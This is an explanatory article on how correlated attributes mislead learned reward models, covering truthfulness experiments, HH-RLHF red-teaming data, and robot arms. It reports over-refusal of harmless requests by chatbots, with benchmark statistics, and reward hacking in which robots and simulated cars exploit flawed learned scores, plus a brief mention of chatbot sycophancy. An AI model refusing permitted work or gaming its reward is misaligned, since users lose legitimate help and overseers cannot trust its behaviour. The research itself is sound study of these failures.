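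This argument applies to a model that is given both ratings, and 15,000 pairs should have been enough for such a model to estimate the weights well. Even if the labels had been as noisy as human choices usually are, the standard error on the difference between the weights would have been around 0.07 at a correlation of 0.9, much smaller than the true difference of 0.5. Labels from a formula are easier to learn from, except for the ties.

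The real models had to infer from an embedding how truthful each answer was and how well it followed instructions, and they were not very good at it. A model that recovered the formula would get every pair right except ties, but no model's average accuracy reached 70%. Strong correlation probably makes the task harder. If truthful answers nearly always follow instructions too, a single measure of overall quality predicts the labels almost as well as the correct weighting of the two attributes, so training does little to make the network represent them separately.

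Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not measure what the models relied on, but the accuracy figures give some indication. Under the same rough assumptions as before, a model that scored 67.6% on the matched test at 0.9 would get about 61% of conflicting pairs right if it had the correct weights, and about 55% if it weighted the attributes equally. The observed 57.8% lies between the two, which would fit a model that gave truthfulness more weight than the formula does because it partly relied on general quality, or one that scored the answers wrongly in some more complicated way. Because every answer has both ratings, the researchers could have estimated the trained model's exchange rate directly by regressing its score gaps on the two rating differences.

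The reversed test could detect only one kind of wrong exchange rate, which is too much weight on truthfulness. If the ratings are whole numbers, the answer that follows instructions better wins almost every conflicting pair. The more truthful answer wins only if it leads by at least four points on truthfulness and trails by one on instruction-following. A model that ignored truthfulness could therefore do extremely well on this test. To detect this, the test would need many more pairs with a large difference in truthfulness and a small one in instruction-following, or a formula with more equal weights.

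Ties, which are pairs with identical ratings and random labels, may also have affected the results. As the correlation rises, the matched test has fewer conflicting pairs and should become easier, but accuracy on it fell by 1.7 points. A wrong exchange rate can hardly explain this, since it causes errors only on conflicting pairs. The highly correlated sets may have contained more ties. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, notes that GPT-4 often gave competing UltraFeedback answers the same score. Random labels lower the best possible accuracy on a test and make the training data noisier. If ties became more common as the correlation rose, they also caused some of the 6.7-point fall on the reversed test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not report how common ties were, and excluding them would have removed this uncertainty.

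If the loss is statistical, as the researchers believe, more pairs with the same correlation should reduce it. They used only one size of training set, so the experiment does not test this. The frozen embeddings may also contain too little information to tell the attributes apart, in which case some of the loss would remain however many pairs they added.

### Formula labels and machine ratings

The formula makes the experiment easier to interpret because the correct trade-off is known and constant, but it may describe what people want poorly. Suppose one answer gets 1 for truthfulness and 5 for instruction-following, while another gets 5 and 3. The formula scores them 4.0 and 3.5, so the false answer ranks higher. Many people would reject an answer with the lowest truthfulness rating however well it followed the instructions. Studies of consumer choice have found similar rules, called non-compensatory.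 The experiment shows how well these models recover a constant trade-off. A rule with a threshold could be easier or harder to recover.

The ratings are also uncertain. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers drawn from UltraFeedback and three other sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the majority 68.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students agreed with each other at about the same rate, so GPT-4 was roughly as reliable as one of them. However, the students judged which answer was better overall, so the results provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 can rate truthfulness separately from instruction-following.

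Raters tend to let an overall impression affect their scores for individual attributes, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays and found this effect in their sub-scores. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved it. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the models than in trained human raters. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), however, the correlation between ratings of accuracy and truthfulness was 0.92 for language-model agents and 0.71 for people. The difference was in the same direction for most other qualities, but not for comprehensibility.

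The natural correlation of 0.63 may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4 rates answers, and the two attributes might be less correlated in human ratings of the same answers. If so, a different row of the table would best represent a dataset labelled by people. The experiment's results would not change, because its correlations were set by design.

### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have directly replicated this experiment as of December 2026. It trained only a small network on top of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, whereas developers usually train the whole language model when they build a reward model. A larger model trained in full would probably measure both attributes more accurately, but it is unknown whether it would also learn a better exchange rate between them from highly correlated pairs.

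Much of the recent work on robust reward models does not address trade-offs between relevant attributes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for example, trains a reward model to separate factors relevant to the reward from irrelevant ones. Truthfulness and instruction-following are both relevant, so this separation does not determine how much of one should make up for a loss of the other.

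The closest later evidence comes from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing which pairs to label when a chatbot has several objectives. The paper tests the method on three language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, including prompts from UltraFeedback. One comparison excluded every pair on which the objectives disagreed and used the same number of labels on other pairs. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though the drops on UltraFeedback were smaller than the largest drops. Without this restriction, the objectives disagreed on 29% to 44% of the UltraFeedback pairs the method selected.

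Excluding conflicting pairs makes the attributes more correlated in training, so these results are consistent with the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. They are weaker evidence about trade-offs, because each label concerned a single objective and the developers set the balance between objectives. Another limitation is that the same reward models supplied the labels and scored the finished chatbots. The results are still evidence against keeping only the pairs on which all objectives agree, a practice Vu and colleagues attribute to several earlier papers. A dataset filtered this way contains no direct evidence of how much truthfulness people would give up for a more obedient answer.

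## Helpfulness and harmlessness when different people ask different questions

Even an unfiltered dataset can lack evidence about a trade-off if people judge one quality on some requests and a different quality on others. The AI company Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF comparisons this way in 2022 to train a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. The two qualities often conflict, since a full answer to a dangerous question helps the person who asked but may hurt somebody else. Yet the comparisons seldom show how a judge who cared about both would weigh one against the other.

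### How Anthropic gathered the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of the same task. In both, paid workers chatted with a language model and, at each turn, picked one of two possible replies to continue with. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or help with a piece of work, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour (known as red-teaming), for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. They picked the more harmful reply, which then counted as the losing reply.

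Over three rounds, Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and largely let the workers decide what each term meant. Because the two sets were separate, Anthropic could leave out the harmlessness comparisons and train a purely helpful model for its next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022).

The two sets of requests are so different that a reward model can fit both without weighing helpfulness against harmlessness. Bai and colleagues suggest that their models may first classify the request and then score the reply on whichever quality applies. This fits their experiments, in which a model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to a red-teamer tends to be the harmful one. Models trained on a mixture did well on both.

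In another experiment, Bai and colleagues multiplied the harmlessness part of the training loss by a constant:

L = L(helpfulness) + λ × L(harmlessness).

A model that recognises the kind of request can fit the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, whatever the value of λ, the weight on the harmlessness loss. λ therefore may not set an exchange rate between the two. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). Bai and colleagues think larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, λ is a poor way to control the trade-off in larger models, which matter most.

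### Confounding by the user's objective

A confounder affects both which comparisons people make and how they judge them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask a chatbot about niche topics. These questions draw answers full of jargon, which the experts like more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that jargon suits niche questions, and would then favour it when a worried patient asks one.

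In HH-RLHF, the confounder is the worker's objective, which determines both what they ask and how they judge the answers. The same person could work under either objective at different times, since Anthropic often invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task if the content upset them. In the truthfulness experiment, by contrast, the correlation was between two attributes of the answers.

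Confounding matters most for ambiguous requests, such as a question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Suppose a share q of the similar requests in the data came from red-teamers. If the reward model cannot tell who asked, it learns that a full answer beats a refusal with probability

P = (1 − q) × P(helpfulness judges prefer it) + q × P(harmlessness judges prefer it).

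If these two groups prefer the full answer 90% and 20% of the time, it wins 55% of comparisons when q is 0.5 and 41% when q is 0.7. The refusal gets the higher score once q passes about 0.57. Anthropic could therefore have made the model refuse such questions by paying more red-teamers to ask about cleaning products, even if no judge's preferences changed.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences the judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. When all pairs of answers are equally likely to come up, Bradley-Terry training on the pooled data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a judge prefers an answer to another one. The Borda count reflects how often judges prefer an answer, but not how much is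 at stake for them. In one example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about a grant for low-income students because most of its users are richer and would rather read something else, even though the students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

### An experiment that broke the link

Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained models on the original HH-RLHF labels and found that the models inferred the objective from the type of request. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective, judging which reply to a red-teamer was more helpful and which reply to an ordinary request was more harmful. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the original objective instead, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the workers.

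Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these added labels to vary the degree of confounding. They define ρ as the probability that a request is the type normally paired with the judge's objective. At ρ = 1.0, the data have the structure of the original HH-RLHF, with helpfulness judged only on ordinary requests and harmlessness only on red-team requests. At ρ = 0.5, the objective and the type of request are unrelated. They trained models on 30,000 comparisons at each of six values of ρ, with half the comparisons for each objective. The models received the judge's objective but not the type of request.

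The experiment compared three architectures, all of which start from the same frozen Llama-3-8B embeddings as the truthfulness experiment:

- The base model appends the objective to the embedding and passes both through one network, which outputs a score.
- The multihead model first turns the embedding into a shared list of 512 numbers, called a representation. It then has two separate output networks, or heads, one for each objective.
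- The adversarial model adds a classifier to the multihead model. The classifier tries to guess the judge's objective from the shared representation.

The adversarial model trains on the difference between two losses:

L(preferences) − L(classifier).

The classifier adjusts its parameters to minimise its error, L(classifier). The shared network adjusts its parameters to increase that error while still predicting the preferences. In training, the objective and the type of request mostly go together, so a representation that hides the objective should also hide the type of request. The heads then have to rely on other properties of the reply.

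The researchers tested the models on matched cases, which paired the objective with its usual type of request, and on mismatched cases, which paired it with a different type.

| ρ in training | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
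| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

With complete confounding, all three models score just below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial model does worst on these cases, although its accuracy on matched cases ties for its own best. For every architecture, accuracy on matched cases tends to rise as the confounding gets worse, so a developer who tested only on matched cases would conclude that the added labels had damaged the model.

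Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that separate heads make the model more robust to confounding, but the table only partly supports this. On mismatched cases, the multihead model beats the base model by 2.9 points at ρ = 0.5, where there is no confounding, and by only 0.4 points at ρ = 0.9. Separate heads may simply make the objective easier to use, since the base model receives it as a small addition to a very long list of numbers. By contrast, the adversarial term adds 0.8 points to the multihead result at ρ = 0.5 and 2.6 points at ρ = 0.9, so it helps most when there is confounding to remove.

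Even the adversarial term needs some mismatched comparisons. At ρ = 0.9 there are about 3,000 of them, and they raise the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases from 53.5% to 58.9%. The base model is slightly less accurate than that, even with 9,000 mismatched comparisons. A better architecture can thus learn more from a small number of mismatched labels. When there are none, the head for helpfulness has never received a label for a red-team request, and neither separate heads nor the adversarial term can supply that information.

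The matched and mismatched columns are hard to compare because human workers labelled the matched cases and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. Part of the gap between the columns may therefore reflect the source of the labels. The decline within each mismatched column is more reliable evidence, though a model trained at a low ρ was also trained on more of GPT-3.5's labels.

### Refusals of harmless requests

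A chatbot over-refuses when it refuses a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one. Bai and colleagues saw this early in their project, when many of their chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes the chatbot's over-refusal to the harmlessness data for two reasons. A flat refusal is enough to score very well on a red-team request, and it is much easier to learn than being helpful. And because workers picked the worse reply at each turn, the conversations drifted towards harm, so the chatbot never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. Using a larger share of ordinary requests in the reinforcement learning stage partly solved the problem. This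 is the most direct evidence that the structure of HH-RLHF causes over-refusal, but it does not isolate the effect of confounding. Asking red-teamers to pick the best reply might have helped even if the two sets of requests had stayed separate.

Over-refusal rates in more recent models vary widely. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with public weights, many of them small or a few years old. One of their benchmarks, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that look unsafe. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of them and Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.7%. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1%, including a request for help with a website for debate about free speech.

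Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refused harmless requests and how often they produced harmful content, which suggests that safety doesn't require over-refusal. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones, while Airavata gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones despite its many refusals. OR-Bench had earlier reported that safer models did refuse more, across 32 models, so the result may depend on which models researchers include. Rates were similar within a model family, such as Llama or Qwen, and Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that the later stages of training matter more than size or architecture. Those stages include preference optimisation, but also the example refusals and written policies that a developer uses.

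In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) conclude that Anthropic's models refused more often than others probably because of the service through which users reach them, not because of the models' weights. They sent 19 models 141 requests about protein design, in sets of three with the same task but different targets, such as a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Across all three risk levels, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, though the margin of error is wide because only four of the models were Anthropic's. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which suggests that they came from a few standard templates. Rewording the general instructions to the model changed refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points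 for Anthropic's models, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models tested.

In September 2026 Anthropic described one such filter, which screens requests to Claude Fable 5.1 for hacking. A detector reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model helps decide whether to block the conversation. The filter blocks searches for security flaws in compiled programs, although some people have innocent reasons for them. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Claude Opus 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it and accepted more false alarms. Anthropic set this trade-off deliberately, without using preference data.

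Filters also help explain why a model can seem both permissive and restrictive. In June 2026 Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing or bias. A commentary from the same month, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the filters passed around 5% of a user's ordinary queries to a weaker model. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model, and that it still gave harmless replies to most harmful requests. However, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

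None of these studies changed the training data, so they cannot show how much over-refusal comes from judging helpfulness and harmlessness on different requests. This practice probably contributed to the evasiveness of chatbots in 2022. Filters and deliberate policy seem at least as important for the assistants of 2026, but developers rarely publish the preference data that would settle the question. To test the effect directly, researchers could train chatbots at several values of ρ, keep everything else fixed and count how often they refuse harmless requests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured only the accuracy of reward models.

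### Separate scores and the weight between them

When one score mixes two objectives in an uncontrolled way, a natural response is to learn a separate score for each and combine them explicitly, as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did in *Safe RLHF*. Their workers compared the same pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness labels train a reward model, and the harmlessness labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers a higher score. Workers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learns from these labels to put the boundary between the two at zero, because comparisons alone don't determine where it falls.

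The double labelling may be the most valuable part of this design. It supplies the mismatched cases that HH-RLHF lacks, and without such cases Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's separate heads did no better than a single network.

Safe RLHF then trains the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. It does so by maximising

average reward − m × (average cost − limit),

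where m is a multiplier that rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The final value of m is the exchange rate, the amount of helpfulness the chatbot gives up to reduce the cost by one unit. Developers choose the limit, and m then depends on both the limit and the mix of requests. Adding more dangerous requests to the training set would tend to raise m, although nobody's view of harm had changed. Because the limit applies to the average, a very safe answer to one request can also make up for a dangerous answer to another.

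Developers can instead set the weight between the two scores directly, but they can't work out the right weight from the scores themselves. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, give a simple example with two opposed scores, 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². We can think of y as the amount of detail in an answer to a risky question, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full instructions, with the first score measuring harmlessness and the second helpfulness. If harmlessness has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, the best answer is y = 1 − w, so equal weights give y = 0.5. Even with both scores known perfectly, any answer from refusal to full instructions can be best, depending on the weight.

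Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the two scores have no common unit. A Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably judges agree, and judges can easily agree about small differences. Suppose 90% of judges find answer A more helpful than answer B, which gives A a lead of 2.2 points on helpfulness. A also recommends a fatal dose of medicine, but the error is subtle and only 60% of judges notice that A is more dangerous, so A trails by just 0.4 points on harmlessness. Adding the two scores still puts A ahead by 1.8 points.

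This problem would remain even if every judge were perfectly consistent. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two groups of equal size choosing between two answers, A and B. In one version, B is worth 3 units more than A to the first group and 1 unit less to the second. In another version, B is worth 1 unit more to the first group and 3 units less to the second. Both groups make the same choices in both versions, but B has the higher average value in one and A has the higher average value in the other. Recording each judge's objective would therefore not show which answer is better overall.

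Developers cannot train a separate score for each objective if nobody recorded which objective each label reflects. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for such cases, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. The range is wide when the training labels conflict, and a cautious developer can rank answers by the low end of it. The researchers tested this method on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. A standard reward model trained on both objectives scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of the pairs. Ranking by the bottom 1% of the range reduced this to 13%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons from 68.2% to 66.2%. The developer still has to choose which point in the range to rank by, and so how much helpfulness to give up for safety.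 The test did not measure whether the method causes refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

OpenAI took a different approach in 2025 with GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to either answer in full or refuse, depending on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes training based on the model's answer instead. It rewards helpful answers that stay within the safety policy and penalises more severe violations more heavily. A chatbot can then explain in general terms how fireworks ignite and leave out details that would help someone build a bomb. OpenAI reported that this made its models both safer and more helpful on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

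This change reduces the incentive, which HH-RLHF had encouraged, to classify the request and ignore the content of the answer. It also rewards answers between refusal and full compliance. However, OpenAI now sets the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness through its safety policy and the size of the penalties. That may be appropriate, since most users cannot judge how much a particular detail would help a bomb-maker.

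To learn the rate at which people trade helpfulness against harmlessness, a developer would need them to compare answers to borderline requests and choose the better one with both qualities in mind. Other researchers now generate requests in which values conflict, mainly as tests. Bai and colleagues had planned something similar for training, in which red-teamers would pick the best reply instead of the worst. In early trials, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and then reward the least harmful reply, and they often made mistakes when recording their choices.

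## Robot arms that learned the wrong measure of distance

In the chatbot experiments so far, researchers chose test cases in which the usual correlation between attributes did not hold. A robot can run into such cases on its own during training. Developers often teach robots by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries many movements and repeats those that score well. If a faulty reward model supplies the score, training pushes the robot towards whatever the model overrates, including situations where the correlation fails. (The same pressure can make a chatbot agree with its users too readily.) Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robot arms whose reward models had passed the usual accuracy test.

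### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In the other two, a larger arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth or scratches an itch on a person's arm. In each task, a formula gives the true score at every moment. For reaching, the score falls as the tip gets farther from the target and as the joints use more force.

Tien and colleagues started with a policy (the program that chooses a robot's movements) that already did the task well. They replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 motions ranging from expert to useless. Comparing every motion with every other gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. As in the truthfulness experiment, a formula labelled each pair, always marking the motion with the higher true score as better, so a change in people's preferences cannot explain the results.

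The reward model was a small neural network that scored each moment of a motion from measurements such as positions, joint angles and forces. The researchers summed these scores over the whole motion and used the total in the Bradley-Terry formula. They then trained one policy to maximise the learned score and another to maximise the true score.

The dataset is less informative than its 52,326 comparisons make it look. Each one pairs two of the same 324 motions, so the dataset contains no combination of attributes that those motions lack.

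### Accurate models and failed robots

The researchers tested each reward model on 1,770 comparisons between new motions. This was a matched test because they had produced the new motions in the same way as the training motions.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the matched test | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned score | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
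| Success of the policy trained on the true score | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned score of the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned score of the policy trained on the true score | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that, in every task, the reward model gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one. Training had therefore found movements that the reward model scored highly, so poor reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the low success rates.

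A simulated running robot called HalfCheetah shows the other kind of failure, in which the reward model scores the better policy higher but reinforcement learning does not find it. With the largest dataset, the reward model gave 816 points to the policy trained on the true score and only 191 to the policy trained on the learned score.

More comparisons raised the success rate in feeding from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set. In scratching, the rate never exceeded 1.3%.

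### Why the spoon went behind the head

Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind the mouth. The true score falls with distance in either direction, so along this line it behaves like −|x|. Most training motions approached from the front, where |x| equals x, so a model that learns −x ranks those motions correctly. For example, both formulas give −20 when the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth and 0 when it reaches the mouth.

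The formulas give different scores once the spoon passes the mouth. When the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the true score is −20 again, but the learned score is +20, which is higher than the learned score for feeding the person. Because the scores at each moment add up, the robot's total learned score also rises the longer it keeps the spoon there.

The real network used many more measurements than this, but it made the same mistake. Tien and colleagues calculated how its score responded to each measurement and found that it kept rising at a nearly constant rate as the spoon moved past the head, when it should have started to fall. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

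This is an error of functional form, like the straight line fitted to conciseness in the earlier example. Signed and absolute distance behave like two perfectly correlated attributes while the spoon is in front of the head, so only motions behind the head can distinguish them. Removing spurious attributes cannot correct the error, because distance to the mouth is a valued attribute. The feeding model did not improve when the researchers removed its spurious attributes.

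The training data contained some positions on the far side of the mouth, so a different model could have learned the right shape. Another feeding model in the same paper, also given full information, led to a 97.3% success rate. It was probably a larger network, since feeding with the full dataset was the only case in which increasing network size steadily helped. On the reaching task, the largest network did worse than the smallest.

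### Spurious attributes, noisy labels and missing information

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. Its reward model had correctly learned that reaching the target is better than folding the arm, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both. Rotation speed had a slight positive correlation with the true score in the training motions, and the model gave it a small positive weight.

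Even a small weight on an attribute can cause large errors when training can increase that attribute. Suppose a model adds 0.1 points per unit of speed. If two training motions differ in speed by two units, this changes the difference between their scores by only 0.2 points and rarely changes which one scores higher. But a robot that spins at 200 units gains 20 points. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles, speeds and other spurious attributes from the model's input, the robot became much better at reaching. Its success rate fell almost linearly as they left more of these attributes in.

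Noisy labels also made the policies much worse, although accuracy stayed high. One simulated user chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking the better motion, which made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. In the feeding task, the model trained on these labels matched the true score more closely than the model trained on perfect labels did on the training motions, but less closely on the motions that reinforcement learning produced. Across the noise experiments, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

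Hiding information from the feeding task's reward model had the largest effect. When the model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true score succeeded in 99.0% of trials without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not learn what the task was without that information.

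Scratching was hard for a different reason. A good scratch has to touch the right place, move a minimum distance from the last point of contact and stay below a maximum force. The model's inputs were enough to identify a good scratch, but it learned nearly constant weights on a few of them, including the movements of two joints, and the arm flailed. Performance rose sharply after the researchers added a yes-or-no measurement of whether a scratch had occurred.

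### Keeping the robot near familiar movements

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the robot for unfamiliar movements, on which the learned score might fail, but this made the policies worse. They trained a second network to distinguish the training motions from the robot's, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. This network stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the robot could exploit its errors as well as those in the learned score.

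*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports better results with a network that was updated as the policy changed. The method starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the available score and the true score have correlation r. In the paper's theory, the strength of the penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²). Even at r = 0.9, the penalty is still 44% as strong as at r = 0.

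In the traffic simulation, the available score was average speed and the true score was total commuting time, counted as a negative number. Self-driving cars trained on average speed blocked a motorway slip road, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true score fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With the best penalty it rose to −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true score.

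These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report them for the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and a developer would not normally know which strength that is. The penalty also limits improvement. In a pandemic simulation, the best version reached −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the base policy and −2.7 for training on the true score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by preparing for the worst score that has a given correlation with the true one, and reports better worst-case results.

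### Opening the wrong drawer

Small networks and hand-chosen measurements are no longer typical of robot training. *Robometer* (2026) describes a general-purpose robot reward model that learns partly from comparisons between motions. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, and used this model to score the arm's motions from camera images.

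Training on Robometer's scores raised the policy's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the share of trials in which the arm failed and opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training the same policy on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and 10.0% after training on task completion.

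A developer who tracked both the success rate and the model's accuracy would miss this failure, but would catch the ones in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise.

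Luo and colleagues explain the result using the same relation between scores and probabilities as DPO. When training penalises departures from the initial policy, motions that score above the alternatives become more common. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores well above doing nothing and becomes more common, even if opening the right drawer scores as high or higher. The researchers used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong in a second task, stacking cubes. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had predicted and did not raise them in the other two.

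### Choosing which motions to compare

Better comparisons could correct the reward model itself. One way to get them is to collect new comparisons as the robot learns, so that its strange movements enter the training data. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, but the policies still performed poorly. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers took ten motions from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old motions, and trained both the reward model and the policy a little further.

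In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) choose comparisons more selectively from a fixed set of recordings. In some of their tasks, a simulated agent crosses a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Most recordings show the agent walking to the goal and stopping there, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water anywhere on the grid.

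The IMPEC method keeps a range of plausible weights for the reward model instead of a single set. It picks the recording whose rank would most reduce this uncertainty and asks a person to compare it with recordings already ranked. The person can also call two recordings equally good, an option other researchers have used as a separate remedy. IMPEC assumes that preferences are transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, it adds the comparison of A with C without asking. An efficient sorting procedure can rank 30 recordings with at most 119 answers, and the ranking gives all 435 comparisons among them.

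With the same number of answers as ordinary training, IMPEC raised the average true score from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task where the agent must also avoid lava, and from 12.9 to 18.1 on an empty grid. Two of the six tasks showed little improvement. The evidence is fairly weak, because each average covers five runs and only one of the six differences has a p-value below 0.05. In a larger set of 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary training six times. In the lava task, ordinary training needed 1,500 answers, five times as many as IMPEC, to become as consistent.

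IMPEC helps when the recordings contain evidence that separates two attributes but random comparisons would seldom use it. If no recording showed calm water away from the goal, no choice of comparisons could reveal the error. The method also depends on consistent answers, because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place, and transitivity then spreads the mistake to many other comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their labels low and list sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

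In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) also direct the person's attention. Their robot first learns from demonstrations of a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee, and identifies attributes that the demonstrator seems to have neglected, such as distance from a bystander. It then shows the person two motions that differ in such an attribute, with an explanation asking them to focus on it. In simulation, discarding what the robot had inferred from the demonstrations about neglected attributes improved results by up to 30.8% over standard active learning when the robot asked few questions. In a study with human users, this change and the explanations each helped, and combining them helped more.

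However, telling people to focus on one attribute makes exchange rates harder to learn. If people ignore everything else, their answers show whether they want the cup further from the bystander, but not how much closer to a laptop they would let it move in return. The model has to infer the size of the attribute's weight from how consistently people answer.

### Asking people for their reasons

Sometimes two attributes are perfectly correlated in every available motion. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* by attaching a reason to the comparison. In their simulated tasks, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. They swapped the colours for the test.

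Each comparison came with the sentence "the cube is larger". A language model turned this sentence into an embedding, which defines a direction in the space where the reward model represents motions. The method, ReCouPLe, splits the representation of each motion into a part along that direction and a remainder, and the score splits in the same way:

score = score from the stated reason + score from everything else.

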